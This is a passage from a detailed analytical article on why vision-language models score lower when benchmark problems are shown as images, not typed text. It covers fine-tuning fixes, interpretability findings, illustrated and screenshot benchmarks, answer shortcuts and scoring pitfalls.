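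The scores partly support the note. Removing questions that can't be answered from text should raise the text scores, but all three models score lower from text on this subset than on the full set, with GPT-5 at 51.92 percent against 55.44. However, 52 percent is high for questions that truly depend on a missing figure, so some of the answers must also appear in the text.

Missing figures can't be the whole story, though. Sun and colleagues also tried rendered versions of the papers, with these results for GPT-5:

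| Questions | Typed text | Rendered text | Real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 55.44 | 74.36 | 75.19 |
| Questions in the main results | 51.92 | 70.47 | 77.25 |

They take the lower scores on rendered text as confirmation that the gains come from the realistic look of the pages, but most of the gain appears without that look. On the main questions, GPT-5 gains 18.6 points when the paper is given as a plain rendering and another 6.8 when it is given as real pages. On the full set, real pages add less than a point. If the renderings contain only the typed text, neither figures nor a familiar look can explain the 18.6-point gain.

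A model is unlikely to understand a long paper so much better from plain pictures of the text than from the text itself. The gap seems more likely to come from the marking or from a fault in the typed condition, such as papers cut off before the end. On a second measure, word overlap with the reference answer, GPT-5 scores 29.18 from text and 28.28 from real pages on the full set, so the advantage of images disappears. InternVL3-8B falls from 21.60 to 12.51 on this measure, although its score rises when GPT-5 marks the answers. Word overlap penalises long answers and is a poor guide to correctness, but the two measures disagree so much that someone should check the marks by hand.

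### Wikipedia screenshots

Most models show the opposite result on SQuAD, but those results cover only 100 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain of 3.5 points could easily be chance. InternVL3.5-8B's loss of 12 points is too large for that, and Qwen3-VL-8B's loss of 9.5 probably is too.

GPT-5.2's apparent drop of 26 points is almost certainly a mistake. Each of the 100 questions earned full, half or no credit, so every score should be a multiple of 0.5, but the reported score is 71.69. The appendix lists the same number as the model's word-overlap score, so it was probably copied into the wrong row. GPT-5.2's word-overlap score fell from 77.82 with text to 71.69 with screenshots. With a typed instruction, its accuracy on the screenshots was 85.50 percent.

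The two versions of a passage also differ in content. Sun and colleagues print an example about King George's War in which the same paragraph has different wording in the typed passage and the screenshot, and only the screenshot mentions that the war took place during the reign of George II. Some screenshots also cut off pictures or tables. Part of any difference in score may therefore come from these differences in content.

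### Are the test images too unfamiliar?

Because the QASPER result is in doubt, there is little direct evidence left that realistic images shrink the gap. InternVL3.5-8B had no gap on rendered GSM8K problems, but it scored 12 points lower on the screenshots of real web pages than on the same content as text. In the VisTIRA tests, GPT-5's gap grew slightly when blur and paper tint made typeset problems look more like scans.

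Chess gives a more extreme case. Van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about positions shown as photographs of a board, as computer-drawn diagrams, or as text. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4 percent correctly from text, 94.0 percent from diagrams and 61.5 percent from photographs. Pieces seen at an angle are hard to make out, so photographs can be harder for a model to read than diagrams, even though photographs are not rare in training data.

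For arithmetic, the theory also has to explain why Qwen3-VL-8B can copy a problem out of an image and solve the copy but can't solve the problem directly from the image. If an unfamiliar look made the problem hard to read, the copying would suffer too. The theory works better if the look of the image affects the kind of reply the model gives. Models may have learned from training examples to give short answers to questions about pictures, and Sun and colleagues advise developers against relying on short answers to images. A textbook page might then prompt more working than a line of print on an empty canvas. One test would be to put the same GSM8K problems on both, with the same wording and letter size, and compare reply lengths as well as scores.

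## Retraining the models, and looking inside them

If a model has merely learned to give short answers to problems shown as images, a little further training should undo the habit. Sun and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B, and its score on GSM8K images rose from 30.71 to 92.72 percent. Lau and colleagues trained models that already wrote out their working, and those scores rose too. Both results show that training can recover much of the loss, but they are weaker evidence about its cause, because training can raise scores without correcting the original fault.

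### A model as its own teacher

Sun and colleagues call their method self-distillation. It has four steps:

1. The model solves the training problems of a benchmark as typed text and writes out its solutions.
2. A program discards the solutions with wrong final answers.
3. The experimenters pair each remaining solution with a picture of its problem.
4. They fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further, to produce that solution when it receives the picture.

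For a problem like the one about the dance class, the model learns to respond to the picture with the same chain of small calculations that it wrote for the typed version. Training used about 7,000 examples from GSM8K and took around two hours on one graphics processor. The experimenters left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the language model with LoRA, which keeps the existing weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

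They repeated the procedure with a second model and with MMLU as the training material. The text–image gaps, in points and without regard to sign, changed as follows:

| Model | Trained on | Gap on GSM8K, before → after | Gap on MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | 62.85 → 1.37 | 7.43 → 2.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | 62.85 → 8.57 | 7.43 → 0.47 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | 35.48 → 0.16 | 25.90 → 7.16 |
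| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | 35.48 → 2.58 | 25.90 → 1.54 |

The second row is the most informative, because training on MMLU questions removed most of Qwen3-VL-8B's arithmetic gap even though few of those questions resemble GSM8K problems. The model must have learned something more general about responding to pictures of text than tricks for word problems.

Training on MMLU nearly closed the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's text and image scores on that benchmark, but almost entirely because the model got worse at typed questions. Its image score rose less than a point, from 71.01 to 71.73 percent. The remaining gap is 0.47 points, so its text score can be no higher than 72.20, down from 78.44. Training on GSM8K also lowered its MMLU text score by about 3 points or more. Sun and colleagues write that all models maintained or improved their text scores, which isn't true of Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU.

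InternVL3-8B has a different problem. Training on GSM8K doubled its score on MMLU images, from 33.93 to 68.00 percent, but before this training the model had reached 69.09 percent when the format instruction was typed. Its score on typed MMLU questions also rose, from 59.83 to 75.16 percent, and pictures of school arithmetic can't have taught it law or history. The training probably taught it to give answers in a form that the scoring program accepts, rather than to reason better from images.

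### Retraining one part at a time

For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, Sun and colleagues also varied which part they trained:

| Part trained | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.56 | 30.71 |
| Language model only | 94.09 | 92.72 |
| Vision encoder only | 93.25 | 85.29 |
| Both | 93.30 | 92.57 |
| Both, wrong solutions included | 93.71 | 91.28 |

They conclude that adapting the language model is the key. But training only the encoder, with the language model unchanged, achieved 88 percent of the same improvement. The accuracy scores fit two explanations. The retrained encoder may deliver the words and digits in a form that the language model can use more easily, or in a form that, like typed text, tends to make the language model write out steps.

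Leaving the wrong solutions in the training data lowered the score by 1.29 points, or 17 problems, and each version comes from a single training run. Sun and colleagues infer that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. The comparison is a weak test of that idea because the model solves about 94 percent of typed GSM8K problems, so only a small share of the unfiltered solutions would have been wrong. Training on wrong solutions alone would be a much better test.

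### Would one sentence have done the same?

Nobody tested the original model on the same pictures with a plain request to work step by step, an obvious control that Sun and colleagues leave to future work. On MATH-500, where the prompt did ask for steps, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap between text and image scores was under 5 points. If the same request raised its score on the GSM8K images to around 90, the fine-tuning would have taught the model to do by default what it could already do when asked. If the score stayed at 50 or 60, the fine-tuning must have changed something more.

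A second control would train the model on the pictures paired with only the final answers. Sun and colleagues say that answers alone are insufficient because they lack the intermediate steps, but they give this as a reason for their design and do not report testing it. If training on answers alone also closed much of the gap, the written steps would not explain the improvement.

### TIGER: practice on the problems that a model misses as pictures

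Lau and colleagues' training method, TIGER, starts with about 45,000 typed mathematics problems with verified solutions. The model attempts each problem once as text and once as an image, and the researchers keep only those it solves as text but gets wrong as an image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this left 3,401 problems, or about 8 percent.

They then train the model on the images with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight replies to each image, a program scores them, and training makes the better replies more likely. The reward is

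reward = 0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format

where "answer" is 1 for a correct final answer and "format" is 1 if the reply follows the required form, such as putting the answer in a box. Otherwise each is 0. Nothing in the reward depends on copying the text correctly. What counts in training is how a reply compares with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight replies are right, five are wrong but have a box, and one is wrong and has no box. Their rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, respectively. The mean is (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.1 + 0) / 8 = 0.31, and the standard deviation is 0.40. The two right replies then have an advantage of 1.73, the five boxed wrong ones −0.53, and the last one −0.78. Training raises the probability of the two right replies and lowers that of the others. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model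 learns nothing from that problem.

As a control, Lau and colleagues trained each model in the same way on the same problems given as text. All the scores after training are for MATH-500 images:

| Model | Text, before | Image, before | Image, after text practice | Image, after image practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 45.9 | 58.8 |
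| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 79.3 | 82.4 |

After training on problems shown as images, every model scored higher on them than it had originally scored on text. A gap may remain, because the training may also have improved the models' scores on text. Measuring it requires text scores from the same trained models.

The control measures how much a model gains from practicing mathematics without any pictures. That practice accounted for 8.4 of the 11.5 points Qwen3-VL-8B gained, but only 0.2 of the 6.5 points Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained. The largest model may have learned mainly to finish within the 2,048-token limit, since a reply that reaches the limit without a boxed answer scores zero. Its replies to images shrank from 985 to 889 tokens on average. Learning to stay within the limit would help with both typed problems and images.

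The control is at a disadvantage, though, because the experimenters chose problems that the model had already solved as text. When it practises on them as text, many groups will contain eight right replies, and it will learn nothing from those groups. Typed problems that the model finds as hard as these images would be a fairer comparison, and training on them might account for more of the gain. Difficulty could also explain why InternVL3.5-1B reached 49.9 percent after practising on the selected problems but only 44.0 percent with an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Lau and colleagues attribute the difference to the selection targeting the gap, but the selection also favours problems of medium difficulty, from which models learn the most in this kind of training.

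Better transcription doesn't explain the gains. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly both before and after training, but solved 58 more after training. InternVL3.5-1B transcribed four fewer correctly after training, but solved 62 more.

### Beyond rendered text

MathVerse contains math problems with diagrams, in versions that put more or less of the information in the picture. After training on images, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on it rose from 54.5 to 65.8 percent. The control trained on text reached only 57.5 percent, so most of this gain depended on training with images. This is surprising because the training images contained no diagrams.

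Qwen3-VL-8B's gain seems to have come from the vision-only version, where the question itself is inside the picture. TIGER raised its score there from 36.9 to 59.0 percent, while the control reached 39.2. The other three models gained between 1.4 and 5.7 points on that version. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored below the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (41.6) on it, though it was far ahead on every other version. It had also done badly on GSM8K when everything was in the picture. TIGER may have fixed a fault that is unusually severe in Qwen3-VL-8B, in which case the 22-point gain is a poor guide to how much TIGER would help other models.

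Lau and colleagues also trained models to imitate their own correct text solutions when given the same problems as images, which is nearly the same as self-distillation. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 images to 77.1 percent but lowered its score on EMMA, a set of science, coding and mathematics questions with pictures, from 30.6 to 24.1. GRPO raised the EMMA score to 36.3. A model can therefore improve on pictures of text while getting worse on other pictures. This decline isn't inevitable, since self-distillation left scores on MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark with pictures, largely stable in tests by Sun and colleagues.

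### Does training make the internal vectors more text-like?

To see what the training had changed, Lau and colleagues measured the vectors inside the models. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B typed problems with two instructions, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one not, and recorded the vector at the last token in every layer. The main directions in which the two sets of vectors differ form what they call the reasoning subspace. For an image, they then calculated

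activation = length of the part of the vector inside the subspace / length of the whole vector

In two dimensions, if the subspace were the horizontal axis, the vector (3, 4) would have an activation of 3/5 = 0.6. The results on MATH-500 images were:

| Training | Activation | Accuracy on the images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 70.9 |
| Imitation of text solutions | 0.317 | 77.1 |
| GRPO on text | 0.356 | 79.3 |
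| GRPO on images | 0.377 | 82.4 |

Ranking the models by activation gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Within the untrained model, images with higher activation were more likely to get a right answer, with a correlation of 0.43. But these are only correlations. An easy problem might produce both a high activation and a right answer, and training might change the two separately, as imitation did when it raised accuracy by 6 points while activation hardly moved. The text-trained model also got two thirds of the way from 0.315 to 0.377 without any practice on images. Because the subspace comes from comparing two instructions, it may capture a tendency to write out steps more than an ability to reason.

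Activation patching is stronger evidence because it intervenes in the model. Lau and colleagues replaced the untrained model's vectors for the image with those from the trained model, then had the untrained model generate the solution. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 70.9 to 75.2 percent, almost exactly its score on typed problems. With vectors from the imitation-trained model, it reached 74.0 percent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching raised accuracy from 59.2 to 63.4 percent.

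So changing the image's representation is enough to improve the answers, even when an unchanged model generates them. This accounts for 4.3 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's 11.5-point gain, and the rest must come from changes elsewhere in the model. The published comparison doesn't include vectors from the text-trained model, so it is unclear whether training on images was needed to produce the better vectors.

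### Different parts for pictures and text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three models on five simple tasks without retraining them. In the arithmetic task, the model gets a calculation such as 56 + 14, either as text or as an image of large black print on white, and has to reply with a single number. Qwen2-VL-7B got 99.2 percent right from text and 67.6 percent from images, while Gemma-3-12B got 99.0 percent and 87.5 percent. The prompt asks for just a number in both formats, so the gaps can't be due to the models writing out their working for text but skipping it for images. The models could have misread digits in the images, and no transcription scores are available to rule this out.

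For each task, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance. The components are single neurons and attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. They estimated how much each component's output mattered by comparing it with the same component's output on a different problem. They then kept the most important components, replaced the outputs of all the others with those from the different problem, and checked that the model still favoured the right answer.

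The text and image circuits shared only about 18 percent of their components. Circuits with different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between them. The parts that process the question and produce the answer still worked after a swap, but the part that processes the data (the typed calculation or its picture) did not. This suggests that the problem arises while the model is processing the data, before it starts on the answer.

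The vectors for an image also resembled those for the matching text only in later layers, after much of the image's information had already passed to the vectors for the question. Nikankin and colleagues therefore took image vectors from a later layer and inserted them into an earlier one. This raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about a third of the gap. They tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the best for each task, so the gain would be somewhat smaller on new questions. Extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the same treatment helped typed text less than images in 79 percent of the comparisons.

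Two later papers dispute the idea that images become usable late in the model. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues that the earlier evidence for late alignment relied on indirect measures. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) moved image vectors in the opposite direction, from early layers to late ones. In PaliGemma2-10B, this raised the model's raw score for the answer by about 3.6, whereas doing the same with text vectors lowered it by 16.7. The paper also found that image vectors in Qwen2-VL hardly change from layer to layer, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Nikankin and colleagues got from moving them in the same family of models. But the tasks differ, and a vector can be usable without resembling the vector for the matching text. Late alignment is a possible cause of the gap, but this has not been established.

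### Heads that read

*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identifies attention heads that copy text out of images, which it calls "OCR heads". These heads concentrate on the image patches containing the words a model is about to write. The paper distinguishes them from retrieval heads, which copy from typed text, and uses experiments that switch off selected heads to confirm their role in reading.

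*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds less separation. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the attention heads that transcribe text in images overlap with those that copy typed text. Training a model to specialise in OCR mostly changed the strength of existing heads and created few new ones.

If transcription relies largely on general copying mechanisms, a model could copy a problem out perfectly without passing the numbers to the parts that do arithmetic. That would fit Qwen3-VL-8B's behaviour on GSM8K, but it is a conjecture, because neither paper tested whether the heads that copy a number also supply it when the model calculates. If training changes the strength of parts that already exist, that would also help to explain why two hours of it can have such a large effect.

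### What a successful repair proves

When Sun and colleagues trained only the language model, the vision encoder's output stayed the same, but the score rose from 31 to 93 percent. For this model and this style of picture, the encoder's output must therefore have already contained the words and digits.

It is still unclear why the language model failed to use it. The training examples trained the model to write long solutions to problems shown as images. They also gave it thousands of examples of turning visual tokens into the numbers in a sum, on the same canvas and in the same typeface as the test. Either could have produced the improvement, and the training did not separate them.

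TIGER is evidence that shortened reasoning isn't the only cause of the gap. Its models already wrote about as much for images as for text, yet three of the four still gained far more from training on images than from training on the same problems as text. But the gaps between their image and text scores were only 5 to 11 points, so shortened reasoning is still the most likely explanation for most of the 63 points that Qwen3-VL-8B lost on GSM8K.

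Testing the retrained model without letting it show its working could reveal how much of its improvement came from learning to write out the steps. The model would answer GSM8K problems with only a number, both as images and as typed text. If it scored no higher on the images than the 31 percent it scored before retraining, the fine-tuning had taught it to show its working and little else. If it scored well above 31 percent and close to its score on the typed problems, it had also learned to calculate from images.

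## What the gap means for trusting multimodal benchmark scores

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B do about equally well on GSM8K when the problems are given as text. When Sun and colleagues gave them the same problems as images, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 31 percent and InternVL3.5-8B solved 95 percent. Someone choosing between the two models to read screenshots or scanned worksheets would learn almost nothing from their text scores.

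Qwen3-VL-8B solved nearly all of the problems from its own transcripts, and from the images themselves after a little further training. Its 31 percent score therefore doesn't show that it is bad at arithmetic or can't read the images. Readers can't use a text score to predict performance on images, or a low image score alone to tell why a model failed. Both mistakes are easier to make when the images contain more than text, as they do in most multimodal benchmarks.

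### The same arithmetic as illustrated scenes

GSM8K-V, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, turns all 1,319 GSM8K test problems into sequences of cartoon-like scenes, about four per problem. In one problem, Violetta has $20 and needs crayons in five colours at $2 each, so she gets 20 − 5 × 2 = 10 dollars in change. In the illustrated version, the model has to count the crayons, read the price from a sign, and infer from the order of the scenes that she buys them. GPT-4.1 split each problem into scenes and described them, an image generator drew the scenes, and human reviewers had faulty images redone.

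| Solver | Typed problem | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 91.15 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.68 | 59.06 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.75 | 47.34 |
| GPT-5 | 95.00 | 30.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.01 | 26.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.32 | 15.16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.67 | 10.77 |

InternVL3.5-8B had no text–image gap on rendered GSM8K problems, but it loses 80 points on the illustrated scenes in GSM8K-V. A good score on rendered text therefore doesn't show that a model can handle illustrations. Qwen3-VL-8B scores about as badly on the scenes as it did on rendered text, but probably for a different reason. It did badly on rendered text mostly because it skipped the working, whereas the GSM8K-V prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The "Thinking" version of the model, which reasons at length before answering, scored only 26.46 percent on the scenes.

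GPT-5's score probably understates what it can do, because Yuan and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. The scenes also contain irrelevant objects and misleading details that the typed problems lack. The annotators could solve the problems despite these distractions, but the distractions make the comparison with text less fair.

To find out what the images add, Yuan and colleagues also gave models the text that an OCR program found in the scenes, and the written descriptions from which the scenes were drawn:

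| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Typed problem | 94.92 | 78.32 |
| Scene descriptions | 55.11 | 31.92 |
| Scenes | 29.57 | 15.16 |
| OCR text only | 11.98 | 3.11 |
| Scenes and OCR text | 33.06 | 16.45 |

OCR text alone is nearly useless because much of the problem isn't written down. In one set of scenes, a customer says "I want these", and only the picture shows what "these" are. Transcribing the problem and then solving it, the safest method for rendered text, therefore fails on illustrations. Adding OCR text to the scenes can still help. GPT-4o scored 39.50 percent when given the scenes and text from a different OCR program, PaddleOCR-VL, which was 10 points more than with the scenes alone.

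In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o loses 39.8 points when it goes from the typed problems to written descriptions of the scenes, and another 25.5 when it goes from the descriptions to the scenes themselves. About three fifths of its loss therefore appears before it sees any image. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the gap comes from visual perception and from connecting images to language, which they base on the typed and illustrated problems having the same meaning. As they point out, a description may list apples in one scene and omit them from the next without stating that someone ate them. GSM8K-V therefore partly measures the ability to work out an unstated event, which is hard for these models in text too.

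Weak arithmetic accounts for few of the errors. In a classification of Gemini-3-Pro's mistakes, 53.2 percent were failures to infer something the scenes implied, 42.8 percent were failures to perceive something visible, and 4.0 percent were errors in setting up or calculating the sum. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model did the initial labelling, but the 4.0 percent figure would have to be a large underestimate for arithmetic to be the main problem.

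Training on other visual mathematics doesn't necessarily help either. Yuan and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other groups had trained to reason better. On average, these versions scored 3 to 4 points higher than the original on three benchmarks made up largely of diagrams and plots, but 0.4 points lower on GSM8K-V.

### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) changed less of each problem. It took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced words for things that can be drawn, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with generated pictures, leaving the rest as text. Its benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

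A question had to pass three checks, all made with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

1. Each picture had to show the intended thing in the context of the question.
2. The model had to answer the typed question correctly, but get it wrong when the chosen words were missing.
3. It had to answer correctly when captions of the pictures stood in for the original words.

For a sample of 213 pictures, two people chose which of four options each one showed. They were right 92.0 and 89.2 percent of the time. Most pictures were therefore recognisable, though the wrong options were often easy to rule out.

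All 42 models scored lower with pictures than with text, by 4.2 to 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. The gap averaged 10.1 points for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and 25.5 for the others. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger in other ways, so these averages exaggerate the effect of reasoning alone. Two versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, differed less, with a gap of 10.9 points for the reasoning version and 18.4 for the ordinary one. Asking ordinary models to think step by step had no consistent effect. The gap widened by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and shrank by about as much for Qwen3-VL-8B.

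Among open models without special reasoning training, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller, and computation explained only a quarter of the variation in the gap. The correlation was much stronger when the gap was measured as a percentage of each model's text score, but the gap still shrank by only about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

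For a third condition, Hua and colleagues replaced the same words with images of the words themselves. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Text | Words as images | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

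For the first five models, most of the loss comes from trouble recognising what a picture stands for, since their scores drop much less when they are given an image of the word instead. LLaVA-OneVision-7B does almost as badly with rendered words as with pictures. It may have trouble reading the words or handling images in the middle of a sentence.

The size of the gap is also a poor way to rank models. In the table, Gemini 3 Flash has the smallest gap of all 42 models, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 answer more questions correctly with pictures. Gemini's gap is small partly because its text score is lower. When Hua and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark using GPT-5-mini for the two checks based on right and wrong answers, Gemini's text score rose to 98.3 percent and its gap to 7.7 points. The nine models they retested stayed in the same order, so the ranking by gap is more reliable than the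 individual figures.

A model's gap on one benchmark may also be a poor predictor of its gap on another. Eight of the models also had scores on the SEAM tests, which cover chess, chemistry, music and graphs. Models that scored well on one benchmark generally scored well on the other, but the correlation between their gaps was −0.03, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. When Hua and colleagues applied the same word-for-picture method to 73 GSM8K problems, the gaps agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across nine models. The method of turning text into images may therefore affect the gap more than the subject does.

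GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost less than a point when only a few words of each question were shown as images. In Shi's small test, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 lost little or nothing when passages were shown as images, but the test required no arithmetic. Neither result shows how the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models would do on word problems shown entirely as images.

### MMMU-Pro: one name, several scores

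*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of college-level questions about charts, diagrams, maps and other pictures. It presents its 1,730 questions in two main ways. In the standard setting, the model receives the question as text and the picture separately. In the vision setting, it receives a single screenshot or photograph containing both, with varied fonts and backgrounds. The vision setting is therefore close to image mode, but the standard setting differs from text mode because it still includes a picture.

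Both settings usually have ten answer options, and the official score is the average of the two. Yue and colleagues also report the standard setting with about four options, for comparison:

| Model | Standard, 4 options | Standard, 10 options | Vision | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
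| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.6 | 34.1 | 27.0 | 30.6 |

An official score that averages results on typed and screenshot questions can hide a large difference between models. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and Qwen2-VL-7B have nearly the same official score, but LLaVA is 3.9 points better when the question is typed and 3.0 points worse when it is in a screenshot. Qwen2-VL-7B is the better choice for a user who mostly works with screenshots, although its official score is slightly lower.

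The results resemble those on rendered text in two ways. LLaVA-OneVision-72B copied the text in the screenshots about as accurately as InternVL2-Llama3-76B did, but scored 14 points lower in the vision setting. GPT-4o also wrote shorter replies in the vision setting, and more of each reply described the image and less analysed the question. Telling it to copy out the question first changed its score by only 0.3 points.

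Recent scores are much higher, but they often come from different versions of the test. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that evaluates models, uses the standard setting with four options. On 1 September 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.08 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.84. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated. OpenAI reports an overall score instead. LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro*, a page that collects published results, gives these figures from OpenAI's launch table of July 2026:

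| Model | Standard, 4 options (Vals AI's run) | Overall, no tools (OpenAI's figure) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.84 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.27 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.47 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.03 | 78.4 |

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives a third figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 84.6 percent with tools.

The difference of 6 to 7 points in the table combines the effects of more answer options, the screenshots, and any differences in prompts and settings, so it isn't a measure of the text–image gap. In 2024, GPT-4o's score fell 10.7 points when the number of options rose from four to ten, and another 4.3 when the question was moved into the image. Readers also can't work out the vision score from OpenAI's overall score. If that score is the official average of the standard and vision settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's 83 percent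 could come from 84 and 82, or from 88 and 78.

Comparisons with people also need care. Yue and colleagues estimated human scores on the screenshots from results on the original MMMU, assuming that people would do equally well in both settings, rather than testing them. That assumption is reasonable for clear screenshots, but the benchmark has no measured human gap to compare with a model's.

### Questions that models can answer without the picture

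Models can also get a question about a picture right without using the picture. Yue and colleagues give the example of a question in the original MMMU that asks for the stages of a virus infection labelled in a figure. A text-only model replied that it couldn't see the image, but chose the right option because only one option listed the stages in the usual order. While building MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues removed questions that text-only models could usually answer.

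To measure how common such shortcuts are, *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. Each benchmark was run in four ways: with the correct picture and question, with only the picture replaced by one from another example, with only the question replaced in the same way, and with both replaced. The answer options stayed the same. TheQuestions were paired with unrelated pictures instead of blank ones because models may behave unpredictably on input unlike anything in their training.

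On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the combined vote of three models was right about 77 percent of the time with the correct diagram and 61 percent with an unrelated one. With both the diagram and the question replaced, it was right 26 percent of the time. Most of the score above guessing therefore didn't depend on having the correct diagram. On MMBench, the models did 41 points better than guessing when the question was unrelated to the picture. For example, if the picture shows two animals helping each other and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory", a model can probably choose "symbiotic" without the question.

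Judging by overall scores, only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the picture and the question, and even these contained shortcuts in some categories. One of the four uses COCO photographs. On its questions about the relative positions of objects, the models answered 54 percent correctly with an unrelated picture, compared with 32 percent when the question was replaced too. On MMMU-Pro, which wasn't among the four, Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 32 percent normally, 16 percent with an unrelated picture, 14 percent with an unrelated question, and 6 percent with both replaced. The three models in the combined vote date from 2024, but Madaan and colleagues found similar shortcuts in the newer Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on benchmarks such as MMBench and MMMU-Pro.

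*MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more extreme case, in which a model did better without the figures. On 661 university mathematics problems with figures, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was right 40.85 percent of the time with the figure and 50.53 percent without it, a difference too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that images can act as noise and that the model relies mainly on the text.

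Other results in the same study cast doubt on that conclusion. Without figures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.72 percent, beating a model nearly eighty times its size by 11 points. With figures, it scored 33.74 percent, less than 3 points below Claude Opus 4. A small model is unlikely to be that good at university mathematics, so it seems more likely that the marking or some of the stored answers were wrong. The scores also hardly changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the printed figures with hand-drawn copies or photographs. The models may ignore the figures, or they may read all three versions equally well.

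Shortcuts, such as guessing the answer without the picture, raise scores on multimodal benchmarks, and the text–image gap lowers them. A single score can reflect both effects, so a model with a middling score may be poor at reading questions in screenshots, good at guessing, or both.

Comparing questions with pictures to questions without them can't separate these effects, because the questions themselves differ. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by using questions from a school mathematics competition. Models did worse on questions with figures than on those without, while students found the ones with figures easier. The figures therefore seem to make the questions harder for models, but the result doesn't measure the size of a text–image gap.

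### What a sound report needs

The most useful evidence is a model's scores on the same problems given as text, as images, and as the model's own transcripts of those images. When the images contain more than text, benchmark reports should also give scores with the picture replaced, the question replaced, and both replaced, as Madaan and colleagues recommend.

A reader also needs the exact prompts and settings, since changes that seem minor can move a score more than the choice of model does. These are some of the larger effects:

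| What changed | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction moved from the image to typed text | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 94.9 → 4.5 |
| Font | Several benchmarks and models | Up to 47 points |
| Step-by-step prompt instead of a direct one | MMMU-Pro standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.7 → 55.0 |
| Rules for finding the answer in a reply | MMMU, an open model | 8.9 → 55.1 |

The last row comes from *Learning to Look* (2026), which scored the same model replies twice. The default scoring program couldn't find the answers in long replies and marked them wrong, so the researchers rescored the saved replies with better rules. This kind of fault could easily create a false text–image gap if a model writes longer replies in one mode than in the other.

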